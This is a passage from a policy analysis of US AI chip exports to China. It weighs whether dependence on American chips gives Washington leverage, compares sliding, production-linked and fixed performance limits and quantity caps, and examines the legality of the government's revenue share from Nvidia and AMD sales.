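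Horinger is only one Chinese site, and Cottier and Bye think two others may slightly exceed it, but it gives a sense of the scale of the sales. A million H200s would provide about as much computing power as 12 Horingers, or nearly nine-tenths as much as Colossus 2. Actual deliveries have been far smaller. Nvidia's $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China, or roughly 80,000 chips if all were H200s, would add about as much computing power as one Horinger.

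## Whether dependence gives the United States leverage

Chip sales add to China's computing power, which is a drawback of the dependence strategy. Its supporters expect leverage in return, because Washington could threaten to stop the sales unless China made concessions. Such a threat works only if Chinese buyers cannot quickly switch to other chips, the United States is willing to lose the sales, and earlier threats have not already led the buyers to prepare for a cutoff.

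### Hirschman on trade and power

The economist Albert Hirschman gave the classic account of this kind of power in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). He studied how Nazi Germany gained influence over its smaller neighbours by becoming their main trading partner. By 1938 Germany bought more than half of Bulgaria's exports, while Bulgaria accounted for about 1 percent of Germany's trade. Ending this trade would have ruined many Bulgarian exporters but had little effect on Germany's economy.

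Hirschman distinguished two effects of trade on power. The "supply effect" makes a country stronger because it imports goods it needs, above all for war. The "influence effect" gives a country power over its trading partner because it can stop the trade. When Nvidia sells an H200 to a Chinese company, the supply effect favours China and the influence effect favours the United States. Supporters of denial worry about the supply effect, while supporters of dependence count on the influence effect.

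The influence effect is stronger when the partner gains more from the trade and when replacing that trade would be slower and more painful. Hirschman added that industries that depend on the trade will press their own government to stay on good terms with the other country.

In *Beyond asymmetry* (first published in 1978), Hirschman (2009) criticised his earlier work for looking only at the imbalance. He argued that a dependent country pays far more attention to the relationship than the dominant country does, so it works harder to escape dependence than the dominant country does to maintain it. This fits the chip trade fairly well. The Chinese government has funded a domestic chip industry for years, whereas the US government reversed its policy on the H20 in three months. A commentary on interest.co.nz applies Hirschman's supply effect to countries that now try to make their own semiconductors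 and stockpile rare earths.

### Farrell and Newman on chokepoints

Hirschman wrote about trade between pairs of countries. In *Weaponised interdependence*, the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) look instead at networks, which tend to concentrate around a few hubs. Their main example is SWIFT, the messaging service that banks use to send each other payment instructions. By 2016 it served some 11,000 financial institutions and carried more than 6.5 billion messages a year.

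A government with power over a hub can shut a rival out, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect, or watch what passes through, which they call the panopticon effect. To do either, it needs legal or physical control of the hub, as well as domestic laws and agencies that let it give orders to the hub's operators. The United States could spy on internet traffic, for example, but had no institutions for ordering American internet companies to cut other countries off.

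Washington meets both conditions for AI chips. Nvidia and AMD are American companies, and BIS can refuse them an export licence. But a company that has bought a chip needs nothing more from Nvidia to run it, whereas a bank needs SWIFT for every payment and suffers as soon as SWIFT disconnects it. Farrell and Newman separate their theory from cases in which one country lacks another supplier for a particular good, and chip sales are closer to those cases.

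In the best precedent for using chips as leverage, the buyer also needed a continuing supply. In April 2018 the Commerce Department barred American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment. ZTE used American chips in most of its products, and within weeks it stopped its main operations. To get the ban lifted, it paid a $1 billion fine, put another $400 million in escrow and replaced its board. Washington got the terms it asked for, but Farrell and Newman think the episode also led the Chinese government to rethink its reliance on foreign chipmakers.

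### What a cut-off would reach

ZTE used up chips as it made phones, but an AI developer keeps its chips for years, so a cut-off stops only future deliveries. Suppose a company has 100,000 H200s and plans to add 100,000 a year. The table compares how a cut-off would affect this company and one that rents the same amount of computing from an American cloud provider.

| Time since the cut-off | Share of planned capacity if it owns its chips | Share if it rents |
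|---|---|---|
| First day | 100% | 0% |
| One year | 50% | 0% |
| Two years | 33% | 0% |

The company that owns the chips would also lose access to repairs, but the effect would be gradual. If 5 percent of its chips failed each year and it could replace none of them, it would still have about 90 percent after two years. Withholding software updates is a weaker threat, because the company's current version of CUDA would keep working and a third party could download newer versions for free and pass them on. The company would mainly lose Nvidia's help with faults and with tuning new models.

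Washington would have leverage over chips already delivered to China if it could disable them remotely. Wang and Delach recount that in July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoors" in the H20, and state media warned that foreign chips might be shut down. Nvidia denied the allegation. A chip with a remote off switch would give Washington as much leverage as a rental contract, but it would also give the Chinese government a strong reason to keep the chip out of the country.

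Renting gives the United States much more leverage than selling. A cloud provider can close an account within minutes and, while computing power is scarce, rent the same chips to someone else, so it would lose little revenue by cutting off a customer. Renting also creates what Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, because the customer checks and usage records that the House Select Committee on the CCP recommended would show what Chinese developers are doing. A cautious Chinese company would respond by keeping its most important work on chips it owns.

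The November 2026 rule on remote access shows how fast a restriction on rented computing can take effect. By 4 December, according to *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), data centre operators with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and banks had put loans for related projects on hold. The server makers Dell and Supermicro had reportedly told customers in Southeast Asia that they could not deliver existing orders.

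When the United States limited Chinese companies' rental of AI chips abroad, it did not ask China for anything in return for access. The limits were therefore not coercion, which Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines as exploiting a position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage. The Bureau of Industry and Security's stated aim was to stop Chinese companies from getting around the existing restrictions. The limits also reduced some of the dependence that the United States could most easily have exploited. Some dependence remains because Chinese companies may still build data centres inside the United States and use them from China, as Nanos and colleagues point out.

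### The dilemma as a two-period game

Threatening to cut off chips gives the buyer a reason to prepare for the next threat, but Washington gets no concessions if it never threatens. A simple game with invented payoffs shows how these two problems interact.

Suppose Washington can make one demand in each of two years:

- **Demands:** Giving in costs China 5 in the first year and 8 in the second, when Washington saves its larger demand for a crisis. The United States gains the same amounts.
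- **Cut-off:** Losing the chips costs China 10 if it is unprepared and 3 if it is prepared. It costs the United States 2 in lost sales.
- **Preparation:** China can prepare in the first year at a cost of 3, but the benefit arrives only in the second year.

China gives in when it would lose less by doing so than from a cut-off. An unprepared China therefore gives in to either demand. A prepared China refuses the second, because it would lose 3 from a cut-off and 8 from giving in. Washington then has no reason to make the threat, since it would lose 2 and gain nothing by carrying it out.

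| First year | China prepares? | American gain, first year | American gain, second year | American total | China's total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington makes a threat | Yes | 5 | 0 | 5 | 8 |
| Washington waits, and China expects a threat later | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Washington waits, and China expects no threat | No | 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Washington does best if it delays its threat and China trusts it enough not to prepare. But China loses 3 by preparing and 8 if it is threatened while unprepared, so it prepares whenever it puts the chance of a later threat above 37.5 percent. China can also work out that Washington would gain 8 by threatening it while it is unprepared, so it should expect the threat and prepare. Washington's best move is then to threaten immediately and settle for 5. Supporters of dependence usually want to save the leverage for a serious crisis, but in this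 example China would prepare before Washington used it.

The result depends on China being able to prepare in time and for less than it would lose by giving in. If preparing took two years, or cost more than 8, both threats would succeed and the United States would gain 13. Huawei's shortage of memory made preparation slow in 2026. But China also wants its own chip industry for other reasons, and would pay for much of it even if it fully trusted Washington. If preparing for a cut-off adds only 1 to what China would spend anyway, China prepares once the chance of a threat exceeds 12.5 percent.

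The game also assumes that China believes the threat, although carrying it out would lower Washington's payoff by 2. American officials who think that chip sales endanger national security would find a cut-off worthwhile in itself, which makes the threat believable. But if Washington would rather not sell the chips at all, China has little reason to believe the promise that sales will continue if it gives in.

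### The H20 and rare earths in 2025

The administration restricted H20 sales in April 2025 without attaching a demand, but it later traded the restriction away for rare-earth magnets. The exchange mostly returned both countries to where they had been in March, with China able to buy H20s and American manufacturers able to buy magnets.

China had the stronger threat in those talks. It refines about 90 percent of the world's rare earths and makes a similar share of the magnets. It began requiring export licences for some of these metals and magnets on 4 April, two days after Trump announced sweeping tariffs and five days before US officials told Nvidia that the H20 would need a licence. Carmakers need a steady supply of magnets, as ZTE did of chips, so factories with a few weeks' stock soon faced a shutdown. But Chinese AI companies could still use every H20 that Nvidia had delivered. Finding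 other magnet suppliers would also take years, because other countries had few plants to separate the metals.

A second confrontation that autumn ended similarly. In late September the Commerce Department extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms. On 9 October China announced much wider rare-earth controls, which covered even some foreign products containing small amounts of Chinese material. After Trump and Xi met on 30 October, each government suspended its measure for a year. China had used its control of rare earths to delay an American export control. The United States is not known to have gained as much by withholding AI chips.

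China's October move also casts doubt on the idea that dependence on American chips restrains it. Nvidia had been free to sell the H20 again since the summer, and China escalated even though Washington could have stopped those sales in retaliation. But the H20 was a weak chip that Chinese regulators were already telling companies not to buy, so the episode is less informative about how China would act if it depended on better chips.

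China faces the same dilemma with rare earths, because restricting exports encourages the United States to develop other supplies. In July 2025 the US Defense Department agreed to become the largest shareholder in MP Materials, an American rare-earth miner, and guaranteed it a minimum price. If new mines and magnet factories succeed, another Chinese embargo will do less damage.

China is further along in preparing for another chip cut-off. Wang and Delach quote a December 2025 commentary in Economic Daily, a state newspaper, which argued that a temporary loosening could not repair the loss of trust. Wang and Delach put Chinese support for the domestic chip industry at up to $70 billion. It is hard to say how much of that support the H20 halt caused, because China had already learned the same lesson from the ZTE ban and the 2022 controls.

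China now has means of pressure other than rare earths. In August 2026 it tightened controls on exports of drone parts to the United States, with immediate effect, in response to a series of American trade restrictions, according to Global Times' *China retaliates against latest US restrictions with a range of swift countermeasures* (2026). A foreign ministry spokesman called the November rule on remote access "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry promised countermeasures if the United States persisted.

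Such threats seem to affect American decisions. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that Trump suggested Lutnick may have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed, the Singapore company under investigation for smuggling, to avoid a "blow up" with China. But the threats did not stop the administration from issuing the remote-access rule on the day Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi.

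### Whether the seller depends on the buyer

Critics can use Hirschman's argument against the sales. He warned that industries that depend on trade with a foreign country will lobby on its behalf, and Nvidia lobbied hard to keep its Chinese market. In the quarter when Washington restricted the H20, the chip brought in about a tenth of Nvidia's revenue, and would have brought in about 15 percent without the restriction. Every future cut-off would mean a loss for a company whose chief executive could call the president, while the benefits of leverage over China would be uncertain and spread across the United States.

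Kessler, the head of BIS, also pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. A Chinese negotiator who knew this would have reason to doubt that the United States would stop selling the chips.

The federal budget is a much weaker source of dependence. If the government took 25 percent of all $2.4 billion that Nvidia earned from licensed sales in the quarter to October 2026, it received $600 million, about as much as it collects from all sources in an hour. Officials could cite the money in favour of the sales, but losing it would barely affect the budget.

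Nvidia's own dependence has also shrunk. The $2.4 billion was well under 5 percent of its revenue, which had been $57 billion in the same quarter a year earlier and had grown rapidly since. When the shipments stopped, Nvidia left licensed Chinese sales out of its forecast. Its indirect dependence is harder to measure. Nanos and colleagues estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China, more than one and a half times the power of Colossus 2. That trade also earns Nvidia money and would soften the effect of any cut-off in legal sales.

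By late 2026 the United States could stop licensed sales more easily than in 2025, but the Chinese government was less afraid of losing them. Reuters reported in November that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. A threat to withhold chips puts little pressure on a government that is already refusing them. Farrell and Newman expect a country to resist such pressure better when its government can overrule the businesses that profit from the network. Beijing did so when it limited H200 imports even though Alibaba and ByteDance wanted the chips.

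### The best defence of the leverage argument

A supporter of the dependence strategy can reply that AI developers need new chips almost as regularly as carmakers need magnets. With the world's AI computing capacity growing about 3.3-fold a year, a company with 10 percent of it would have about 3 percent after a year without new chips, even if all its old ones still worked. Chinese chipmakers could not fill the gap in 2026, and moving a large training run off CUDA takes much longer than moving inference. On this view, Beijing can turn H200s away only because Chinese companies still have other sources, including smuggled chips and data centres abroad. If Washington cut off those sources, licensed sales would become much more valuable to China, and the threat to end them would give Washington much more leverage.

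This is a good argument for tighter enforcement, which supporters of denial also want, but it less clearly justifies large sales. Washington can bargain with chips it has never sold by offering to allow their sale, as it did with the H20 in July 2025. If ITIF is right that the ban suited China, neither an offer to lift it nor a threat to reimpose it would give Washington much leverage.

The leverage could also work without outsiders seeing it, because a threat that deters never has to be carried out. Chinese leaders might hold back from some hostile step because they fear losing access to chips. Farrell and Newman include deterrence among the uses of network power, but the game above leaves it out because it counts only concessions. Deterrence of this kind is more plausible in a trade dispute than in a crisis over Taiwan, the case that worries Washington most. A government planning an attack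 could stockpile chips first, and a war would probably stop TSMC from making Nvidia's chips for anyone.

Timing is a harder problem for the argument that selling chips gives the United States leverage. China would miss American chips most while Huawei is short of memory, but that is also when each American chip adds most to China's computing power. Hirschman's influence effect (the leverage the seller gains) and supply effect (the strength the buyer gains) therefore grow together, and both will fade once Chinese chipmakers can meet domestic demand.

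## Rules that keep exported chips a set distance behind

As a compromise between free sales and a full ban, officials and analysts have proposed selling China chips that stay a set distance behind a benchmark. The limit can follow the best American chip or the best chip China mass-produces, or it can stay at a fixed number until officials change it. The choice matters because American chips have been improving faster than Chinese ones.

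### Limits that follow the best American chip

Before 2022 the United States generally tried to stay one or two generations ahead in key technologies. *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (Phillips-Robins and Tan, 2026) gives the example of the first Trump administration's 2018 restrictions on Chinese chip producers, which withheld only some of the newest manufacturing equipment and singled out particular companies as security threats. Chinese buyers could therefore get better technology each time American companies moved ahead.

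Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, rejected this "sliding scale" in a speech on 16 September 2022 and said the United States should keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies, including advanced chips. *Schrödinger’s Cat Emerges from the Bag*, a commentary on the speech from the think tank CSIS, adds that he wanted to degrade rivals' battlefield capabilities and cited the American measures against Russia as a model. The first chip controls followed in October. They set a fixed performance limit, which the administration later tightened, so the gap between the chips Americans and Chinese could buy grew with each new generation.

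The Trump administration returned to the sliding scale in 2025, in several versions. Lutnick's offer of the "fourth best" chip defined the gap by product rank. In August 2025, Trump considered a Blackwell chip with 30 to 50 percent less performance, which defined the gap as a percentage. Officials also reportedly planned to sell chips "about 18 months behind the state of the art", which defined it as a fixed delay.

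Ranking is the loosest of these limits because Nvidia decides how many products are on the list. If it sold its newest chip in four versions, its fourth-best chip would still be from the newest generation.

A fixed delay works much like a fixed percentage as long as chips improve steadily. If the best chip becomes *g* times as fast each year, a chip that is *d* years old has this share of the best chip's speed:

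share = 1 / *g*ᵈ

If the best chip's speed improves by 50 percent a year, an 18-month-old chip is 54 percent as fast as the best one (1 / 1.5¹·⁵). If the best chip's speed doubles every year, the share falls to 35 percent. A delay therefore becomes stricter when progress speeds up, unlike a percentage cut.

All these limits are easy to administer, since officials know what Nvidia sells and don't have to estimate what Huawei can make. They also keep the exported chip good enough to attract Chinese buyers. Their weakness is that they can let China buy far better chips than it could make itself.

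### Limits that follow Chinese production

Moolenaar proposed a different benchmark in the August 2025 letter to Lutnick from the House Select Committee on the CCP. Under his "rolling technical threshold", the United States would sell only chips that are at most marginally better than the best China can produce at a commercially relevant scale. He advised against limits such as Lutnick's "fourth best" or a 50 percent cut.

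The threshold would use four measurements that BIS already applies to chips: TPP, memory bandwidth, the speed of links to other chips, and performance density, which is processing performance relative to the chip's size.

American intelligence agencies would assess China's chips every year, and BIS would reset the threshold accordingly. Using several measurements makes it harder to design another chip like Nvidia's H20, which had low processing speed but fast memory and links. Moolenaar also wanted to hold China's total computing power to 10 percent of the American total, counting both Chinese and imported chips.

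The *Semiconductor Controls Adjusted to Limit Exports Act* (SCALE Act), a bill from Moolenaar (April 2026), would cap the performance of exported chips at 110 percent of that of the best qualifying Chinese chip. To qualify, a chip must be made in China and meet at least 25 percent of annual demand from China and the other countries the bill covers. If no chip qualifies, the bill sets a policy of denial.

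Phillips-Robins, who advised Commerce Secretary Raimondo from 2023 to 2025, and Tan made a similar proposal in AI Frontiers the same month. They would allow exports of chips that match the latest widely available Chinese ones, with no 10 percent margin. Nvidia could then compete with Huawei for Chinese customers, but those customers would not automatically benefit from faster American progress.

Many Chinese companies would probably have bought an Nvidia chip as fast as Huawei's 910C if their government had let them, although Huang said in December 2025 that they would refuse another weakened chip. Huawei sold out of the 910C in 2026, and an Nvidia chip of the same speed would have saved developers from having to move away from CUDA.

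### The fixed limits in the January 2026 rule

When the administration put Trump's H200 decision into the export rules, it set fixed limits rather than either of these moving ones. Under the January 2026 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a chip qualifies for case-by-case review if its TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The TPP limit is more than four times the main 2023 limit. The H200 is well below both new limits, with a TPP of 15,832 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes a second. BIS probably left the extra room for AMD's MI325X, the other chip it gives as an example.

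The exporter also has to meet several conditions:

| Subject | What the exporter must show |
|---|---|
| Quantity | Shipments to China total at most 50 percent of American shipments of the same product, measured in TPP |
| American supply | The sale delays no American order for any of the exporter's advanced chips and diverts no factory capacity from American users |
| Use | No military or weapons use, and no remote access for banned users |
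| Customer screening | The buyer checks who uses the chips, and the exporter lists remote users from China, Russia, Iran and several other places |
| Models | A buyer that rents out the chips does not pass models trained on them to undisclosed users |
| Testing | An independent American laboratory confirms the chip's specifications before export |

The 50 percent cap limits total shipments to China to half of total shipments to American customers, counted from when the product went on sale rather than year by year. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, estimates that Nvidia had sold two million H200s, 85 percent of them (1.7 million) to American customers. Half of that is 850,000, and AMD's chips bring the allowance to the equivalent of about 890,000 H200s. CNAS expects this number to stay nearly constant because American customers have mostly moved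 on to newer chips.

The cap also rules out chips that Nvidia designs only for China. A Blackwell chip with half the speed of a B200 would have a TPP of 18,000, which is below the limit. But Nvidia could not export any, because the cap is half of a chip's American sales and this chip would have none. The rule also covers only chips that were already on sale in the United States when BIS published it.

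The easier review applies only to exports from the United States. The law firm Baker McKenzie explains that shipments from other countries still face a presumption of denial. To qualify, chips made in Taiwan must therefore first enter the United States, where they become subject to the 25 percent tariff. Sales to Chinese companies' data centres outside China also still face a presumption of denial.

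### What happens to each limit over four years

Suppose the best American chip has a TPP of 60,000, about the same as a B300, and the best mass-produced Chinese chip has a TPP of 12,000, about the same as Huawei's 910C. Suppose also that American chips improve by 50 percent a year and Chinese chips by 20 percent. The last three columns show the most powerful chip each kind of limit would allow.

| Years from now | Best American chip | Best Chinese chip | Half of the American chip | 110% of the Chinese chip | Fixed at 21,000 |
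|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60,000 | 12,000 | 30,000 | 13,200 | 21,000 |
| 1 | 90,000 | 14,400 | 45,000 | 15,840 | 21,000 |
| 2 | 135,000 | 17,280 | 67,500 | 19,008 | 21,000 |
| 3 | 202,500 | 20,736 | 101,250 | 22,810 | 21,000 |
| 4 | 303,750 | 24,883 | 151,875 | 27,372 | 21,000 |

If the limit is half the speed of the best American chip, the chips China can buy are at first 2.5 times as fast as its own. After four years, they are six times as fast. Chinese companies would then gain more from each imported chip than they do now, even though their government had done no more to earn it and the American rule had not changed.

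The limit based on Chinese production stays 10 percent above the Chinese chip, but falls from 22 percent to 9 percent of the best American chip. It would block the H200 today, but the H200 would fall within the limit on processing speed after one year and, if Chinese memory also improved by 20 percent a year, within the limit on memory bandwidth after two.

The fixed limit starts 75 percent above the Chinese chip, which makes it more generous than Moolenaar's. By the third year it is almost level with the Chinese chip, and in the fourth year it allows only chips slower than China's own. Chinese buyers would then want American chips only because of CUDA or a shortage. Leaving the limit unchanged for long enough therefore turns a policy of dependence into one close to denial.

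The growth rates in the example are assumptions, and the real gap may be widening faster. Feith (2026) told senators in June that Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027. In the example, the gap grows only from five times to 12 times. If Chinese chips improved as fast as American ones, a chip half as powerful as the American chip would remain 2.5 times as powerful as the Chinese one, and the choice of benchmark would matter much less.

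### How many weaker chips add up

Limits on chip quality do little to restrict China's total computing power if Chinese companies can buy as many chips as they like. Moolenaar warned in his letter of "death by a thousand sub-threshold chips". As long as Huawei sells everything it makes, an American chip no better than Huawei's still adds its full computing power to China's total. A quality limit makes large clusters more expensive and less efficient, but limiting their combined size requires a cap on quantity.

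The 50 percent cap only partly does this, because each product has its own allowance. If BIS also licensed H100s and the other AMD chips that meet the limits, China could buy the equivalent of 2.3 million H200s, according to CNAS.

Phillips-Robins and Tan would instead cap China's total, letting in American chips as long as the United States keeps about eight or nine times as much computing power. They estimated in April 2026 that it had nine to 12 times as much. Suppose that the American total equals nine million H100s. China's total is then between 750,000 and one million, and the different caps leave this much room for H200s, each of which counts as one H100:

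| Required American advantage | Most that China may have | Room if China has 750,000 | Room if China has 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 1 | 1,125,000 | 375,000 | 125,000 |
| 9 to 1 | 1,000,000 | 250,000 | 0 |
| 10 to 1 (Moolenaar's letter) | 900,000 | 150,000 | 0 |
| 20 to 1 (SCALE Act) | 450,000 | 0 | 0 |

By comparison, the roughly 890,000 H200s that the January rule allows would cut the American advantage in this example to between 4.8-to-1 and 5.5-to-1.

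A ratio allows more sales as the United States builds more data centres. CNAS estimates that American computing power grows about threefold a year. If the American total rose from the equivalent of nine million H200s to 27 million, while China reached two million without new American sales, a 10-to-1 rule would leave room for 700,000 H200s. However, Chinese companies would know that their supply depended on how fast Americans were building, which would discourage them from committing to American chips.

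By published estimates, Moolenaar's caps would have blocked all sales when he proposed them. China had about 19 percent as much computing power as the United States in mid-2025, according to the Atlantic Council, nearly twice the 10 percent cap in his letter. The SCALE Act lowers the cap to 5 percent and counts chips that Chinese companies use remotely. China was at 8 to 11 percent in April 2026, so every application would have faced a presumption of denial.

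The bill's production test would probably have had the same effect. Chinese companies received two million AI chips of all kinds in the first half of 2026, or about four million a year at that pace. A Chinese chip would therefore need annual output of about a million to meet a quarter of demand, and Huawei's most common model, the 950PR, was due to reach only 750,000. Demand was also higher than shipments, which makes the test harder to pass. The bill does not specify whether to count chips or computing power.

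The House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Introduces SCALE Act To Create Objective Chip Export Standards* (2026) describes a bill that lets American companies keep competing abroad where it is safe. The bill's stated policy includes "crowding out" Chinese chipmakers with American hardware. But in 2026 the SCALE Act would not have allowed American companies to sell any chips to China, so it would have worked as a denial policy until China's share fell or Huawei's output rose.

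Moolenaar's letter was more favourable to renting and would let Chinese companies use chips up to the same threshold through American cloud services. The November 2026 rule on remote access places a higher priority on keeping Chinese companies out. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the rule requires data centres to check who directly or indirectly owns their customers.

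### How well Washington can measure Chinese capability

Any limit based on China's chips or its total computing power can only be as accurate as the estimates used to set it. To estimate the total, analysts have to know how many chips Chinese companies already own, how many Chinese factories can make, how many are imported legally or smuggled in, and how long each type lasts. Estimates of Huawei's chip output alone differed about fourfold for 2025.

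Small errors in the total can cause large errors in sales, because the allowance is the difference between two big numbers. In the table above, raising the estimate of China's stock by a third, from 750,000 to one million, cuts the allowance by two-thirds under the 8-to-1 rule and to zero under the 10-to-1 rule.

An error in a yearly estimate also affects a year's worth of orders, and those chips stay in use for several more years. Phillips-Robins and Tan point out that DeepSeek probably trained its 2025 models partly on Nvidia chips that arrived before the tighter controls of 2023. They doubt that spy agencies are well suited to this kind of commercial research and would add industry sources. They also want officials to decide in advance which mistake would be worse. If officials worry more about helping China than about losing sales, they should choose a higher ratio, which leaves room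 for error.

The policy officials favor may also influence their estimates. The administration's estimate of Huawei's capacity rose sharply between June 2025, when officials were defending the controls, and December, when they were weighing sales of the H200. New information may explain some of the change, but officials who want to sell chips would have the same reason to estimate high under a rolling threshold. The SCALE Act makes an overestimate hard to correct because its limit cannot fall from one year to the next unless the commerce secretary identifies a specific security threat.

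A Chinese company that wanted better American chips could also try to influence the limit by showing off a powerful prototype, which an American official might take as proof of what China can make. Phillips-Robins and Tan would therefore count only chips that China makes in commercial quantities. The 25 percent test in the SCALE Act explicitly excludes prototypes.

Huawei has the opposite incentive, because a higher limit means stronger competition from Nvidia. It could hide its progress or split its output among several models so that none reaches 25 percent. China's chipmakers and AI developers therefore have reasons to mislead Washington in opposite directions, and the Chinese government would have to choose between them.

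Even with honest figures, the chips can be compared in more than one way. Officials who approved the H200 judged it partly against Huawei's linked systems, which they considered comparable, but a single H200 outperforms a single 910C by enough to fail a 110 percent limit.

### How firmly officials can hold a limit

The January rule can be applied without estimating Chinese capability, but several of its conditions depend on what exporters and their customers choose to report. For example, Chinese companies must screen their own users, even though Chinese law requires these companies to help the military and security services. CNAS thinks it is unrealistic to expect honest reports in such cases. The laboratory tests confirm a chip's capabilities but don't show where it goes. CNAS wants BIS to require technology that checks a chip's location, which Nvidia has reportedly developed.

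The supply condition is so strict that BIS can hardly enforce it as written. H200s compete with Blackwell chips for TSMC's advanced capacity, and TSMC's chief executive said that capacity was about three times short of demand. H200s also need high-bandwidth memory, and SK Hynix, which makes roughly 60 percent of the world's supply, had sold its whole output through 2026. An exporter could hardly promise that extra chips for China would not delay any American orders.

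McGuire argues in *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China* that the rule would block most or all exports if officials applied it faithfully, but would protect very little if they applied it loosely. The government would also struggle to prove that an exporter had knowingly made a false promise. BIS evidently read the supply condition loosely, since it approved hundreds of thousands of chips within four months.

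It seems to have taken the cap more seriously. BIS had approved 879,868 chips by 11 May 2026, according to ABC News, which is 99 percent of CNAS's estimate of the allowance. The close match may be partly luck, because CNAS had to guess how many H200s Americans had bought. But BIS approved only about a quarter of what companies had requested, which is some evidence that a numerical cap can hold under industry pressure.

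The limits may not last. BIS issued the January rule without advance notice or public comment and can raise the limits the same way. CNAS regards the rule as a statement of current policy because officials may also approve exports above the cap. CNAS expects chipmakers to seek permission to export more advanced chips next.

The reasoning behind the rule would make those requests hard to refuse. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement of the rule, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), Kessler said that controls "should evolve with changes in technology". Officials defended the H200 partly because it was a generation behind Blackwell. Blackwell will also be a generation behind once Nvidia's Rubin is widely available.

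McGuire calculates that if BIS applied the 50 percent formula to the GB300, a top Blackwell product, in 2027, China could buy 2.5 million of them. That would increase the computing power China installs that year by more than 1,000 percent compared with using only Chinese chips. He concludes that the United States should sell China no AI chips at all. A threshold tied to Chinese production would also prevent the GB300 sale, because the chip would remain far above 110 percent of anything Huawei mass-produces.

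## The government's share of chip revenue

Besides limiting which chips China can buy, the Trump administration has twice sought a share of the revenue from chip sales to China. In August 2025 it sought 15 percent of Nvidia's and AMD's revenue from certain chips, under an arrangement it announced without publishing a rule. In January 2026 it imposed a 25 percent import tariff on H200s bound for China. The tariff has a firmer legal basis than the earlier arrangement.

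### The 15 percent arrangement of August 2025

Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the US government 15 percent of their revenue from Chinese sales of Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308 in exchange for export licences. The Financial Times first reported the arrangement on 10 August 2025, and Trump confirmed it the next day, according to Associated Press' *‘We negotiated a little deal’* (2025). He said he had asked for 20 percent and Huang had bargained him down to 15, as SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia, AMD to pay US government 15% of revenue* (2025) reported. No American company had previously agreed to pay a percentage of its revenue for an export licence, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA, AMD To Pay 15% Of Chinese H20 And MI308 AI Chip*.

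The administration promised Nvidia H20 licences in mid-July and issued the first ones in August. The timing suggests that Nvidia had to give the government a share of its chip revenue to get them, but a BIS official told Export Compliance Daily (2025) that the licences did not list the payment as a condition.

On 27 August Kress, then Nvidia's chief financial officer, told investors that the government had expressed an "expectation" of a 15 percent share but had published no regulation requiring it (Fortune, 2025). Nvidia warned in a filing that any such request could expose it to lawsuits, raise its costs and help competitors that did not have to pay. Without a written rule, the government could make Nvidia pay mainly by threatening to refuse its next licence.

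Nvidia had little H20 revenue to share with the government. In the August filing, quoted by Capital Brief, it said it had not yet shipped any H20s under the new licences. By November it had earned only about $50 million from H20s sold under those licences, according to Game Industry Library's (2025) summary of Nvidia's next filing. The government's 15 percent would have been $7.5 million. In August, HotHardware had estimated that the payment could be $3.45 billion, based on sales of about 1.5 million H20s for $23 billion. That estimate depended on Chinese companies buying as many H20s as they had before the ban, but the Chinese government told them not to.

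### The constitutional ban on export taxes

The US Constitution provides that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." Three Supreme Court cases show how strictly the courts apply this Export Clause:

- ***Pace v. Burgess* (1876):** Congress taxed tobacco but exempted exports, and exporters had to buy a stamp for each package to prove it was going abroad. The Court allowed the charge because it paid for preventing fraud and did not depend on how much tobacco was in the package or what it was worth.
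- ***United States v. IBM* (1996):** The Court struck down a federal tax on insurance premiums where the insurance covered exports in transit. It refused to make an exception for general taxes that do not single out exports.
- ***United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998):** The government charged shippers 0.125 percent of their cargo's value to maintain harbours, and called it a user fee. The Court unanimously ruled that it was a tax when applied to exports, because the value of a cargo is a poor measure of how much an exporter uses a port.

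The government may therefore charge exporters for a service, but the charge must match the service. A 15 percent share of revenue rises with the price of the chip, even though an expensive chip takes no more work to license than a cheap one. The share is also 120 times the rate of the harbour charge the Court rejected.

A defender could argue that the payment is not a tax because Nvidia agreed to it, and that a government that can ban the exports can also charge for allowing them. But Nvidia could not lawfully sell the chips without a licence, so its consent was not fully voluntary. Courts have also often ruled that the government may not make people give up a constitutional right to obtain a benefit, even one it could refuse them. The constitutional objection to the payment is strong, although the Supreme Court has never ruled on a negotiated payment like this one.

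### The ban on licence fees

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law behind most of the chip controls, bars the government from charging for the "submission, processing, or consideration" of a licence application. Several former officials told Export Compliance Daily that the provision made the revenue-sharing arrangement legally doubtful, and one read it as banning any fee connected with a licence.

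The wording leaves room for the government to argue that it charged nothing for considering the applications and only took a share of later sales. That argument is weaker if officials approved the applications because the companies had agreed to pay, since the payment would then have been part of what officials considered.

### The administration's answer

The administration defended the arrangement as good policy before settling its legal basis. Trump called the H20 obsolete and argued that the United States deserved something for allowing its export. Bessent presented the arrangement as a model for other companies. On 12 August, the White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said the Commerce Department was still working out the arrangement's legality and mechanics.

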